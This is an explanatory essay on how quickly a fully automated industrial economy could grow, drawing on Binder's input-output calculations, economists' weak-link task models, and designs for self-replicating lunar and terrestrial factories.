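An economy that doubles about every year soon needs more raw materials than people have mined in all of history. To test how this would affect growth, Binder raises the capital that mines and wells need per unit of output and recalculates the growth rate.

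Binder worries most about copper. Miners worked ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and work ore with about 0.5% today, and halving the grade means digging and crushing twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock would require roughly another 800 million tonnes, as much as miners have produced so far. Binder estimates that this would push the poorest ore in use down to about 0.37% copper. At five times today's capital stock, the poorest ore would contain 0.25%, and each tonne of copper would need twice as much mining equipment as today. At ten times, it would contain 0.15%, and each tonne would need 3.3 times as much equipment.

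Copper may become much harder to extract at concentrations below about 0.1%. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that copper this sparse no longer forms grains that miners can separate from the rock. Its atoms are instead held within ordinary silicate minerals, and releasing them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder concedes that his projection probably breaks down near this point. There may also be too little copper. If the copper in use has to grow in proportion to capital, a tenfold economy needs about 8,000 million tonnes, but geologists estimate total resources, including undiscovered ones, at only 5,000 to 6,000 million. An economy that doubles every 1.2 years would grow tenfold in four years.

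It would have to replace much of its copper by then, and aluminium can take copper's place in most uses. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper for the same thickness but has a third of the density, so an aluminium cable that carries the same current is thicker and weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use it. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger, which is a drawback in a robot's wrist but not in a factory. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, so using it would relieve the shortage of ore, but it would also increase the demand for power, because smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity.

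Metals have little effect on the growth rate. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much capital, growth at emergency use would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77, because these mines are a small part of the economy. Iron is even less of a concern, since the poorest ores in use still contain about half as much iron as the best.

A few minor metals could be harder to obtain than their cost suggests. Dysprosium, a rare earth used in heat-resistant magnets for motors, comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so greatly increasing its supply would mean mining far more of the others than anyone wants. An automated economy could do this and stockpile the surplus, but it would need access to the deposits.

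### Oil and electricity

Fuel is a harder problem because burning uses it up. People have already used about half of all recoverable oil, and Binder attributes roughly a third of that use to building the capital that now exists. About 1,500 billion barrels remain. Doubling the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion, including what trucks and furnaces burn in the meantime, and growing it to five times its current size would take at least 2,500 billion. Oil would therefore run short within two or three doublings. There is enough coal for many more doublings, but Binder considers burning it on that scale catastrophic for the climate.

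The alternative is to run everything on electricity from other sources, and this slows growth considerably. At emergency plant use, before construction lags, he finds:

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
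| Solar with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Solar and nuclear plants cost little to run but need a lot of capital at the start, and a fast-growing economy is short of capital.

The usual headline figure of 1.2 years does not fully reflect this. Binder gets it by doubling the capital that mines and wells need, which he says covers both poorer ores and the move to renewable energy. But that adjustment lowers growth only to 0.70, while his explicit calculations for all-electric economies give 0.45 to 0.50. So the headline figure describes an economy that still burns fossil fuels. Construction lags cut growth by about a sixth in the headline case, and if they cut it by the same share in the solar case, that economy doubles in about 1.8 years. In his later article, Binder says an all-electric economy would have a doubling time closer to two years than one.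 Even that may be too fast for solar power, because Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of batteries are not nearly enough to keep a solar grid reliable.

Climate policy would therefore be one of the stronger limits on an industrial explosion, but states would have a reason to avoid it. By these figures, a country that kept burning fossil fuels would have almost twice as much industry after five years as a rival that started at the same size but ran on solar power, even if oil and gas needed five times the capital.

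### Faster growth with methods that suit robots

Binder's estimates so far assume that robots use production methods that engineers designed for people. The third part of his series removes that restriction and gives a doubling time of four to eight months. It still assumes no new inventions except the AI and robots themselves.

The most certain saving is in equipment and services that exist only because people work in industry. Robots need no offices, canteens, payroll departments or driver's cabs. Removing these, and building as fast as the quickest projects to date, would bring growth to 0.88 a year, a doubling time of about nine months. Most of the saving comes from office and commercial buildings. Nobody knows how much legal and accounting work an automated firm would still need, and Binder calls his figure a crude estimate.

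Cheaper machines that wear out sooner would save more. A steelworks built to last 30 years makes sense when interest rates are 5%. But if the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold in that time, and the steelworks would be a negligible part of it for most of those years. Owners would do better to build a cheaper, less durable plant and replace it. There are limits to this, because foundations must still carry their loads and power lines their current. Binder asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to judge how far designers could cheapen each kind of capital, and he acknowledges that no measurements support the answers.

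Two smaller changes add to this. AI could manage every plant as well as the best ones, although Binder thinks this could close only about a third of the productivity gap between plants. And because robots would cost around 8% of a current wage, firms could use more labour and less machinery. He warns against taking this calculation too seriously, since it extrapolates from small changes in wages to an enormous one. All four changes together give a growth rate of 1.28 to 1.41 a year, or a doubling time of about six months.

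Older production methods could speed up growth further. For seventy years American industry has replaced workers with machines. Output per worker rose, but so did the capital used per unit of output, and the country's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947. If labour is nearly free, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment allows faster growth than a modern one with five workers and a lot of machinery.

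Binder tests this with tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. He treats each year as a separate economy with its own production methods, but with robots and computers from 2017 doing the work. These economies can trade only goods that have stayed comparable, such as electricity and aluminium, and must make everything else themselves. He finds 97 such goods, and for each one a computer picks the year whose methods allow the fastest growth. With only the goods he can compare in physical units, and with offices removed, the growth rate is 1.12 a year, a doubling time of about seven months. With all 97 goods, better management and shorter-lived equipment, the rate is 1.69 to 1.84 a year, a doubling time of about five months.

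He calls the exercise a grab bag of separate effects, and trusts the result less as he includes goods that have changed more since 1947. Some of the extra capital in a modern mill controls pollution or protects workers. Robots would not need the protection, but a return to 1947 methods would require a government willing to accept 1947 levels of pollution. The construction times in the faster cases also exclude all delays from permits and other regulation, so these cases show how fast industry could grow if governments gave up one of their main ways of slowing it down.

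The third part also doesn't recalculate the effects of using up oil. The fourth part, published since, deals with energy. For an economy without offices but with modern methods, Binder finds a maximum growth rate of 1.15 a year on today's energy supply, apparently before lags. When the same economy runs entirely on today's solar panels, the rate falls to 0.48, and doubling takes 17 months. The generating equipment alone would take 1.6 years to produce the electricity used to make it. Doubling in four to eight months therefore requires fossil fuels or much better energy technology, and most of the fourth part is about lighter, short-lived panels that could provide it.

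### How far the tables can be trusted

The tables are in dollars, while the growth equation uses physical quantities. Binder argues that the industries are narrow enough for dollars to track tonnes and kilowatt-hours closely. Price levels alone don't change the growth rate. If steel cost twice as much, for example, the steel industry's sales and its customers' spending on steel would both double. But the dollar figures can still mislead because each industry combines different products. A dollar spent on machinery can buy part of a conveyor belt or part of a lithography machine, which prints circuits on chips and is far harder to produce in greater numbers.

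Several readers raised this point about chips. One thought that advanced chip production, with its long lead times, might be the main obstacle to doubling each year, perhaps after the first few doublings. He replied, under the name djbinder, that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants. He also admitted that he might be missing a bottleneck hidden within a larger industry. This is a real possibility, because his capital figures do not separate chip plants from the rest of electronics. A shortage of chips could also hold up growth even if chips are a small share of total cost.

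The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy. American factories use imported chips, magnets and machine tools, which Binder's method counts as if domestic industry could make them with its usual equipment. His growth rate therefore applies best to a group of countries that together make nearly everything. A single country cut off from its suppliers would first have to build the missing industries.

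Binder also assumes that average production methods keep working at any scale. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence for the method over five years of ordinary change, but Binder's economy increases machinery's share of output sixteenfold and then keeps doubling. The best factory sites, rivers for cooling and existing rail links would run out early, and new plants might cost more than the average. But manufacturers' costs usually fall as they produce more, and he leaves that out too. It is hard to tell which effect would be larger.

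These uncertainties might change the doubling time by a factor of two or three. Whether full automation happens matters much more, and the tables provide no evidence that it will. Binder assumes that the research needed for AI and robot workers is finished, and that these workers need about as much computing power as a human brain. He argues that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and he allows that they may be right. He finds that if it does happen, the amount of capital that industry needs to reproduce itself is too small to keep growth slow.

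Official statistics would be too slow to track such an economy well. The Census Bureau runs its survey every five years, and BEA then takes years to assemble the tables, so those for 2017 are still the latest in 2026. An economy that doubled every year would grow about 500-fold in those nine years.

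## Economic models of the change-over, and the case for slower growth

An economy that doubles every year would consist largely of construction firms, metalworks and machine makers. The United States has mostly homes, shops, offices and hospitals, and free labour would not convert these into factories. In the first year, its machine makers could equip only a few new factories, no matter how many robots were available to work in them. Growth would therefore start well below its maximum and speed up as the mix of industries changed.

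Binder begins the second part of his series with a simple version of this change-over. An automated industry grows up inside the old economy, receives a fixed share of GDP (the market value of everything a country produces in a year) and reinvests all it makes. If it gets 13% of GDP, roughly what Americans now invest in buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If it gets only 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve years. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years, because an industry that doubles about once a year grows roughly 130-fold in that time.

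For the United States, 0.1% of GDP is about $30 billion a year, which one large company could afford. Persuading nearly every other investor to hold back would delay the change-over by only a few years, as long as that company could still buy what it needed.

### The fastest route for 71 industries

Binder's main model follows 71 American industries. An imaginary planner chooses at every moment how hard to run each industry and where to install new capital. People must be able to consume as much as they do today, foreign trade stays as it is, and no industry can produce more than its installed capital allows. The planner tries to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries at the largest possible scale.

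Other long-term aims would lead to nearly the same path. The turnpike theorem in economics implies that, to produce as many shoes as possible in 20 years, an economy should first build up machinery, metals and construction, and turn to shoe factories only near the end, much as a driver on a long trip takes the motorway even if it is out of the way.

Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because everything else needs energy. Before construction lags, he gets these times:

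| Scenario | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current plant use | 4.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Robots and computing at cost, current plant use | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Robots and computing at cost, emergency plant use | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |

By the third doubling, the economy is growing almost as fast as its methods allow. Machinery and metals double within months, since the country now makes far less of either than rapid growth requires, and machine makers can equip one another first. Energy comes last because it is already a large industry that everyone draws on, which leaves little output to divert, and because power stations need a lot of capital for what they produce.

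Scrapping existing capital for parts and materials would barely speed up the change-over. Americans own about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in housing, shops, offices and health care. People still use most of this capital, and even an unused house contains few parts for a turbine. If the planner could recover an unrealistically high share of the parts and materials, energy output would still double only a few months sooner.

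### Construction lags and savings

Construction lags add more time. If new buildings come into use after half a year and new equipment after about five weeks, the first doubling at emergency plant use takes about four years instead of 2.4.

Consumption slows growth less than one might expect. If people invest at most half of output and all capital has a half-year lag, energy doubles in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If they invest 30% and the lag is a full year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70% does not speed growth further, because the machine makers cannot expand faster. Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling.

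Within a few years, people in an economy that invested 60 to 80% of its output would also consume more than people in one that invested less. A government would still have to persuade voters to wait. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that automation might raise saving without a government policy, because people who live on capital save more than people who live on wages. They add that saving could fall instead if most of the machines belonged to retirees who wanted to spend their wealth.

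Assuming a planner is optimistic, because real firms cannot foresee the whole path and some of them would build the wrong plants. The model also assumes working robots and mature automated factories from the first day. Binder mentions that an economy close to full automation would probably have started making more machines, chips and power stations already, which the model leaves out and which would shorten the estimate. Even so, four to five years is better read as an early date than as a forecast.

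The best time for a government to act would be during the first doubling, which lasts about as long as an electoral term. The next takes about two years. Monthly statistics on machinery and metals would show the change well before total output did. Energy would be the slowest part of the expansion, and power stations and grid connections already need permits in most countries, so a government could use those permits to slow the whole process without having to inspect robots.

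### Weak links

Binder's planner never runs out of labour. Many economists expect a real economy to run out, because some tasks will remain hard to automate for a long time. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to these "weak links".

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Stanford economists, makes the most detailed case for slow growth. It models production as a set of tasks that are all essential. A factory with unlimited welding and no quality control makes nothing it can sell, so output depends mostly on whichever task is scarcest. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, output stays finite even with unlimited amounts of some tasks. If a task accounts for 2% of costs and σ is one half,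 an unlimited supply of that task raises output by only about 2%.

American history fits this picture. Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But they also find that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth from then to 2023. Better machines therefore add little to growth if they keep doing the same tasks. The least certain part of this evidence is the record of when firms automated each task. Jones and Tonetti got it by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic".

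They then simulate the future, and growth speeds up in every case because automation leads to more inventions, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger who heard Jones present this work notes that Jones's fastest scenario has the economy growing 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects automation to come earlier, and so expects growth of at least 30% by then.

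*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a widely cited review of the arguments, replies to this objection that if every task is essential, automating the last few is worth far more than automating the first. If machines took over a constant 1% of tasks each year, growth would be slow for decades and then extremely fast. Jones and Tonetti's simulations follow the same pattern: growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about when that will happen.

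In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that the limit of what machines can handle rises steadily. Growth can continue at its historical pace indefinitely if there is always a harder task left, but machines eventually do every task if human tasks have a maximum difficulty. They justify a maximum by noting that the human brain has finite computing power. They simulate full automation in 20 years and in five, and get growth up to about ten times as fast as in the scenario where hard tasks never run out.

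They also simulate a mixed case, in which AI takes over many office jobs quickly but a long tail of harder tasks remains. For an industrial base, those harder tasks could well be physical. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some essential physical tasks will always limit growth. If computing power is unlimited, this requires at least one task that no finite amount of computing could automate, which is hard to believe because people do these tasks with a brain and two hands. If computing power is limited, the task only has to need a very large amount of computing to automate, which is much more plausible, at least for the first decades.

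### One task in 20

Binder reasons that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow about 20-fold before it ran short of workers. A task model like those above shows what would happen after that. In this model, the present workforce counts as one unit of labour, and one unit of machinery can do as much of any automated task as that whole workforce could.

Until every worker has moved to the last task, another machine adds as much output as another worker would, so the remaining human task does not slow growth at all. After that, output depends on how well machine work can stand in for human work. With *K* units of machinery and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, it is

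output = [0.95 · (*K*/0.95)^ρ + 0.05 · (1/0.05)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

| Units of machinery | Output if σ = 1/3 | Output if σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 38 | 37 | 38 |
| 76 | 60 | 70 |
| 152 | 79 | 119 |
| Unlimited | 89 | 400 |

Erdil and Besiroglu's review also gives the limit of 89, and it treats σ = 1/3 as a pessimistic value. Sceptics are therefore right that a single weak link eventually stops growth, but by then output has grown to many times today's level. On Binder's timetable, the 20-fold increase would take about ten years.

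This result is optimistic because it assumes that every worker can learn the last task and that machines do every other task at least as well as people. If workers could not switch, the limit would fall from 89 to 4.5 for σ = 1/3 and from 400 to 20 for σ = 1/2. If workers could switch freely but a quarter of tasks still needed people, output could grow at most eightfold for σ = 1/3. It would have to do so within eight years to average 30% growth a year, the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu define as explosive.

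Nobody has measured σ for tasks directly. Erdil and Besiroglu instead use estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti cite a newer estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. They explain that such figures differ from the elasticity between tasks because firms also respond to high wages by automating. Tasks could be harder to substitute for one another than the estimates suggest.

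Supervision might be the last task left to people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that people spend checking it would prevent unlimited growth. By the same calculation, output could still grow 100-fold before the checks slowed it. Human oversight would then be both the main control over the industrial base and the main obstacle to its growth, so owners would gain a lot by dropping it.

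### Regulation, adoption and demand

Some weak links exist by choice, such as the jobs of priests and judges, which Korinek and Suh say a society might reserve for people even if machines could do them. If there were enough such jobs, wages could keep rising after full automation became possible. Slowing automation would also benefit workers, but society would forgo a growing share of output.

Governments could go further and restrict AI itself. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They expect the results to resemble those of nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, more than those of nuclear power regulation. They also note that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, yet smugglers got both out. That example is about technology spreading to other countries,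 so it is weaker evidence on whether a government can restrain factories on its own territory, where a mine or a power station is much harder to hide than a blueprint or a computer program. Economists have barely modelled such restrictions. *GATE* (2025), one of the more detailed models of AI automation, leaves out rules on which jobs machines may do.

Firms might also adopt the technology slowly. Computers, electricity and cars all took time to spread, and American growth per person stayed at around 2% a year throughout. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that none of these inventions allowed an economy to manufacture its workers. They think the slowest plausible path from early economic effects to full automation would take 30 to 40 years. Even if output grew 10,000-fold over 80 years, which they would not count as explosive, growth would average about 12% a year.

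They also cite China, where output grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in the best years. China could buy foreign machines and copy methods that richer countries had already developed. An automated industrial base would also start with known methods, but it would have no outside supplier of machines if the whole world were expanding at once.

Some objections concern demand. One is that people have only so many hours to enjoy what they buy. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology. Rich people spend part of their money on the work of others, such as cooks and drivers, so everyone could live this way only if machines did most of that work. Many people may still prefer human teachers, therapists or musicians. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that such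 preferences apply to 5 to 10% of current tasks, but this is a guess.

Land and minerals are a further limit, because nobody can manufacture more of them. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at less than 5% today. If that share stayed at 5% and technology improved by 1% a year, a fully automated economy could grow by 20% a year in their model. Without better technology, growth would eventually stop.

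### Advanced chips

Robots and data centres need chips, and Binder and some of his readers disagree about whether production could keep up. The initial requirement looks manageable. People work only about 2,000 hours a year, so Binder's figures imply that computing equal to 38 million brains running non-stop could replace the entire American workforce of 165 million. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could match about 10 million such brains, and that this capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, it would reach 38 million in under two years, or nearly three years later if a brain's work took ten times as much computing as they assume.

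Continuing to double would be harder. Part of the past increase came from improvements in chips, which would stop in an economy with fixed technology. The most advanced chips also require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, machines that print very fine circuits with light. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* reports that the Dutch company ASML is their only supplier and has a backlog of several years. An undated market note, TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, puts growth in the chip market at 11% a year in constant dollars, a doubling time of more than six years, and describes growth in chip-making equipment as low.

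These figures show how fast the industry expands under ordinary commercial conditions, when firms fear being left with idle plants, not how fast it could expand if cost were no object. Binder's answer to long lead times is to build more chip plants, which assumes that money can speed up such a complex industry. One reader doubted that it can. Another suggested using chips with larger circuits, which need no EUV scanners but would use more electricity for the same work. That would add to the demand on the slowest industry in Binder's model.

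Binder's data are too coarse to settle the dispute, and the sceptics have not shown that any step in making a scanner is impossible to speed up. Measuring how quickly ASML's suppliers could double their output would be more useful than another estimate of what chips cost.

### Physical output and GDP

People disagree about growth partly because they measure different things. Binder is interested in physical output, such as tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity, while most economists forecast GDP, which weights each product by its price. If machines become abundant while human services stay scarce, machine-made goods become cheaper relative to services such as haircuts, so each further increase in those goods adds less to GDP.

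For example, suppose people spend 20% of their money on goods and 80% on services that only humans can provide, with σ = 1/2 between them. If the output of goods doubles every year for five years while services stay the same, it grows to 32 times its original level, but GDP rises by only 24%, or about 4% a year. Even unlimited goods would raise GDP by no more than 25%. GDP would grow faster if owners spent heavily on new machines, because it includes investment as well as consumption.

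How long the industrial base can keep doubling therefore depends on where people are still needed. If machines need people to help make more machines, the base's growth slows after it has expanded 20-fold. If people are needed only in places such as care homes and concert halls, the base can keep doubling. Trammell and Korinek describe this second case, in which machines that build machines multiply without human help while a shortage of labour still limits the production of consumer goods.

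Erdil and Besiroglu find little reassurance in slow GDP growth, because energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively. A government that relied on GDP to judge how quickly industry was expanding could react years too late.

Weak links may also make an expanding economy more fragile. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that they slow the benefits of AI but could bring its dangers sooner, since someone who damages one essential link, for example by attacking the financial system, can disrupt the whole chain. The same dependence would help a government stop an industrial base if the government controlled a part that the base could not replace.

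### Feasible and likely growth

None of these models can establish how likely fast growth is. Binder's planner shows only what is feasible. Jones and Tonetti simulate what firms would do, but the dates they get depend on how soon they assume machines will overtake people at each task.

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth is about as likely as not if AI that can do most or all human work arrives this century. They consider nine objections and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it, but a single one would be enough. Five independent objections with a 13% chance each would reduce the probability of explosive growth to about 50%. They warn that the objections are not independent, since if AI proves less useful than expected, automation would also be slower and regulation easier. In 2021 Davidson used similar growth models and the same 30% growth threshold, and put the probability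 at 30%.

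## Engineering designs for factories that copy themselves

Binder's figures are for an economy with tens of trillions of dollars of capital. Engineers have asked how small a self-expanding base could start, and their designs for seed factories range from 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon to a metal box one metre across. None exists as a working system in 2026. In all of these designs, the factory makes most of its own mass from simple materials, but they differ in where the remaining parts come from.

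### NASA's lunar factory

In 1980 a NASA team spent ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara designing a factory that would build more of itself from lunar soil. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-tonne seed that robots would unpack into a disc 120 metres across. Five paving robots would melt levelled soil with focused sunlight to make a floor. Mining robots, built like front loaders, would dig a circular pit around the factory and fill the pit's inner edge with waste so the disc could expand over it.

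Chemical plants would sort the minerals in the soil and dissolve them in hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and other elements. Fabrication plants would cast parts in iron, aluminium, magnesium and basalt, use lasers to finish the most precise parts, and make electronics. Assembly robots would put the parts together, and mobile robots would install the new machines at the edge of the disc. A canopy of solar cells would cover the whole site and supply its power.

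The team estimated what equipment could make 100 tonnes of its own components per working year:

| Subsystem | Mass (tonnes) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Solar canopy | 22 | – |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Assembly, storage and transport | 6.1–7.2 | 56–76 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
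| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 | – |
| Total | 63–146 | 470–11,500 |

By these figures, the factory would take between 0.63 and 1.46 working years to make its own mass. The planned replication time of one year falls within that range, but the team chose it as a trial value rather than calculating it. The team chose the mass of 100 tonnes in a similar way, partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much. A much smaller seed would need a different design, because some equipment does not shrink well. The smallest practical acid plant weighs about a tonne, and the seed's two weigh only 1.25 tonnes each.

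Chemical processing accounts for most of the uncertainty. The nominal power supply is 1.7 megawatts. A canopy 120 metres across intercepts at most about 15 megawatts of sunlight, from which cells with the 15% efficiency that the team assumed for a related design would produce 2.3 megawatts of electricity. If chemical processing needed 11 megawatts, the canopy would need about five times the area, and the factory would have to build another that size for each copy.

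Freitas and Gilbreath write that the factory's output could reach about a million tonnes a year after 10 years and 4 billion after 18, roughly the output of all human industry at the time. These are working years, and their growth table counts each as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night. The figures also assume that all existing units cooperate on each new one, so that new capacity starts work sooner. Output then doubles about every 1.4 calendar years. If each unit builds only its own copy, doubling takes two calendar years, and output after 20 calendar years is 51,200 tonnes a year instead of 1.2 million.

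### Closure in the lunar design

To check closure, the team proposed listing every part of the factory and asking whether the factory could make it, make enough of it, and make it fast enough. Wherever the answer was no, designers would add a machine and then check that machine's parts too. This process ends only if each kind of part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind. A list that starts with 1,000 kinds of part would end at 2,000 if each required an average of 0.5 new kinds, and at 10,000 if each required 0.9.

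The raw materials have to match as well. The team measured this with an extraction ratio, the mass of soil that the factory must process to get enough of one element for a kilogram of product:

*R* = *O* / (*E* · *I*)

*O* is the element's share of the product, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the chemical plants recover, which the team assumed to be 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so a factory that was half iron would need about 4 kg of soil per kilogram of factory. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million, so a factory that was just 1% copper would need about 750 kg. The plants can extract every element from the same soil, so the element with the highest ratio determines how much soil the factory must dig.

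For a factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry, complete closure requires a ratio of soil to factory mass of 2,984, or about 300,000 tonnes of soil for each 100-tonne copy. The team cut its own design to 18 elements, which lowers the ratio to 45 and the soil to 4,500 tonnes. Both designs reach 90% closure at a ratio of 14 or less. Most of the digging is therefore for the last 10% of closure, and Freitas and Gilbreath suggest that importing 5 to 10% of the mass from Earth might be cheaper.

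The team still aimed to do without imported materials. Freitas and Merkle report that its plans included a chip-making plant of about 7 tonnes. The study's main mass table lists only 3 tonnes for electronics, and the lower estimate of 137 kg for all fabrication equipment evidently excludes electronics. The plan for complete closure was least developed for the equipment that would be hardest to build.

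### Starting with crude machines

A later proposal, *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), begins with a seed that cannot copy itself. The seed would be about 7.7 tonnes of equipment landed on the Moon: excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers, a power station and three humanoid robots. These would build a cruder second generation of machines from poor alloys, and each later generation would be more advanced.

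| Generation | Who controls the machines | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operators on Earth or at a lunar base | Arrive inside finished machines |
| 2 | Operators on Earth | Arrive as complete units |
| 3 | Operators on Earth, with trials of autonomy | 90% made on the Moon, chips imported |
| 4 | Mostly the machines, under close supervision | 95%, and the machines build chip-printing equipment |
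| 5 | The machines, under loose supervision | 99%, including chips |
| 6 | The machines, almost entirely | 100% |

The percentages are targets that Metzger and colleagues put into their model. The model calculates how much equipment people would have to send from Earth if robots met those targets, but does not test whether they could. In one case, landing 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years produces an industry of 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots. In a faster case, landing 41 tonnes produces up to 40,000 tonnes of industry with as many as 100,000 robots.

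Both cases use the same printers, which run whenever there is power in the faster case and half of that time in the cheaper one. The pauses in the cheaper case hold the industry at around 100 tonnes until it can make its own electronics, so it needs few deliveries. In the faster case, the industry grows while it still depends on Earth, so Earth has to send more electronics and robot parts. Halving output in each of six rounds of construction would by itself make the final industry 64 times smaller. The actual difference is about 256-fold, probably in part because fixed projects, such as 80 tonnes of construction equipment in the third generation, take a larger share of a smaller output.

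The other assumptions matter almost as much. If sunlight is available 40% of the time instead of 70%, the final industry is less than a tenth of the size. If the robots assemble machines at a third of the expected speed, the programme either needs about 83 tonnes from Earth or takes six to eight years longer.

The most doubtful assumption Metzger and colleagues made was that each printer could produce half a kilogram an hour, when commercial machines managed 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At the lower speed, one generation might take ten years to build the next. Other methods may solve this. *The Machine to End All Machines* (Ellery, 2018) gives build rates that work out at 0.04 to 0.16 kg of steel an hour for laser printing and 0.8 to 20 kg for electron-beam printing. Electron beams leave a rougher surface and need a vacuum, which the Moon already has. Metzger and colleagues also suggest printing moulds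 and casting the parts in them.

### A machine shop that buys its steel

The Autofac, one engineer's proposal for a self-reproducing machine shop, would stay on Earth and buy its inputs, so at first it would not need to mine or refine anything. It would be a 50 kg shed, one metre on each side, holding robot arms and machine tools a fifth of the normal size. It would build a second Autofac from a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts. About 92% of its inputs would be steel and 6% lubricant and cutting fluid. The other 2% would include wire, grinding wheels, insulation and all the electronics. An AI model in a distant data centre would run the tools and ask a person for help when it got stuck.

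Its designer expects each copy to take about five weeks:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years

The year is how long a machinist would need to make all the machines in an ordinary machine shop. The designer estimated this from the machines' prices by assuming that everything except the cost of steel was wages, and one professional machinist found the estimate reasonable. The factor of 1/5 comes from the smaller size, since a tool moving at the same speed crosses a part one-fifth as long in a fifth of the time. The factor of 1/4 reflects working around the clock, and the factor of 2 allows for robots being clumsier than people.

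The size argument holds for cutting metal. A part a fifth as long in every dimension has 1/125 as much metal to remove, and a tool that makes a cut a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep removes 1/25 as much per second, so the job takes a fifth of the time. Clamping parts, measuring them and deciding what to do next don't speed up in the same way. If these take half of the machinist's year, the estimate rises from five weeks to 16. If the robot also takes ten times as long as a person instead of twice as long, making a copy takes a year and a half.

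Small machines must also be made more precisely. An error of a hundredth of a millimetre does little harm in an ordinary bearing, but it is five times as large relative to a bearing a fifth of the size. The designer acknowledges that electric motors have to be larger in proportion to the rest of a small machine.

The formula makes removing the machinist look easier than it is. Computers have controlled metal cutting for half a century. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a system at the manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand in which six machine tools made about 500 kinds of part. Three operators and a supervisor ran it, while making the same output by hand would have taken about 30 machines and 30 operators. An engineer who commented on the Autofac had worked at a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Its machines often ran unattended for six hours or more, but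 people still had to step in. He knew of no AI in use that could replace worn cutting edges or clear tangled metal shavings.

Other readers objected that the whole economy is already a self-reproducing machine, and that a simplified version would be less efficient. For example, factories use carbide cutting tools because these cut much faster than the hardened steel tools an Autofac could make for itself. The designer replied that the aim is to copy the system as quickly as possible, not to match the efficiency of existing industry. But slower tools also lengthen the copying time, so each simplification has to save more work than it adds.

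The designer's larger plan is to cover part of Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, with a billion Autofacs within about three years. Each would need a kilogram of parts it could not make, so outside suppliers would have to double their deliveries every five weeks. In the last five weeks they would ship about 500 million packages, or 500,000 tonnes of electronics and other parts. At 3 kilowatts each, a billion Autofacs would draw 3 terawatts, about 15% of humanity's present energy use.

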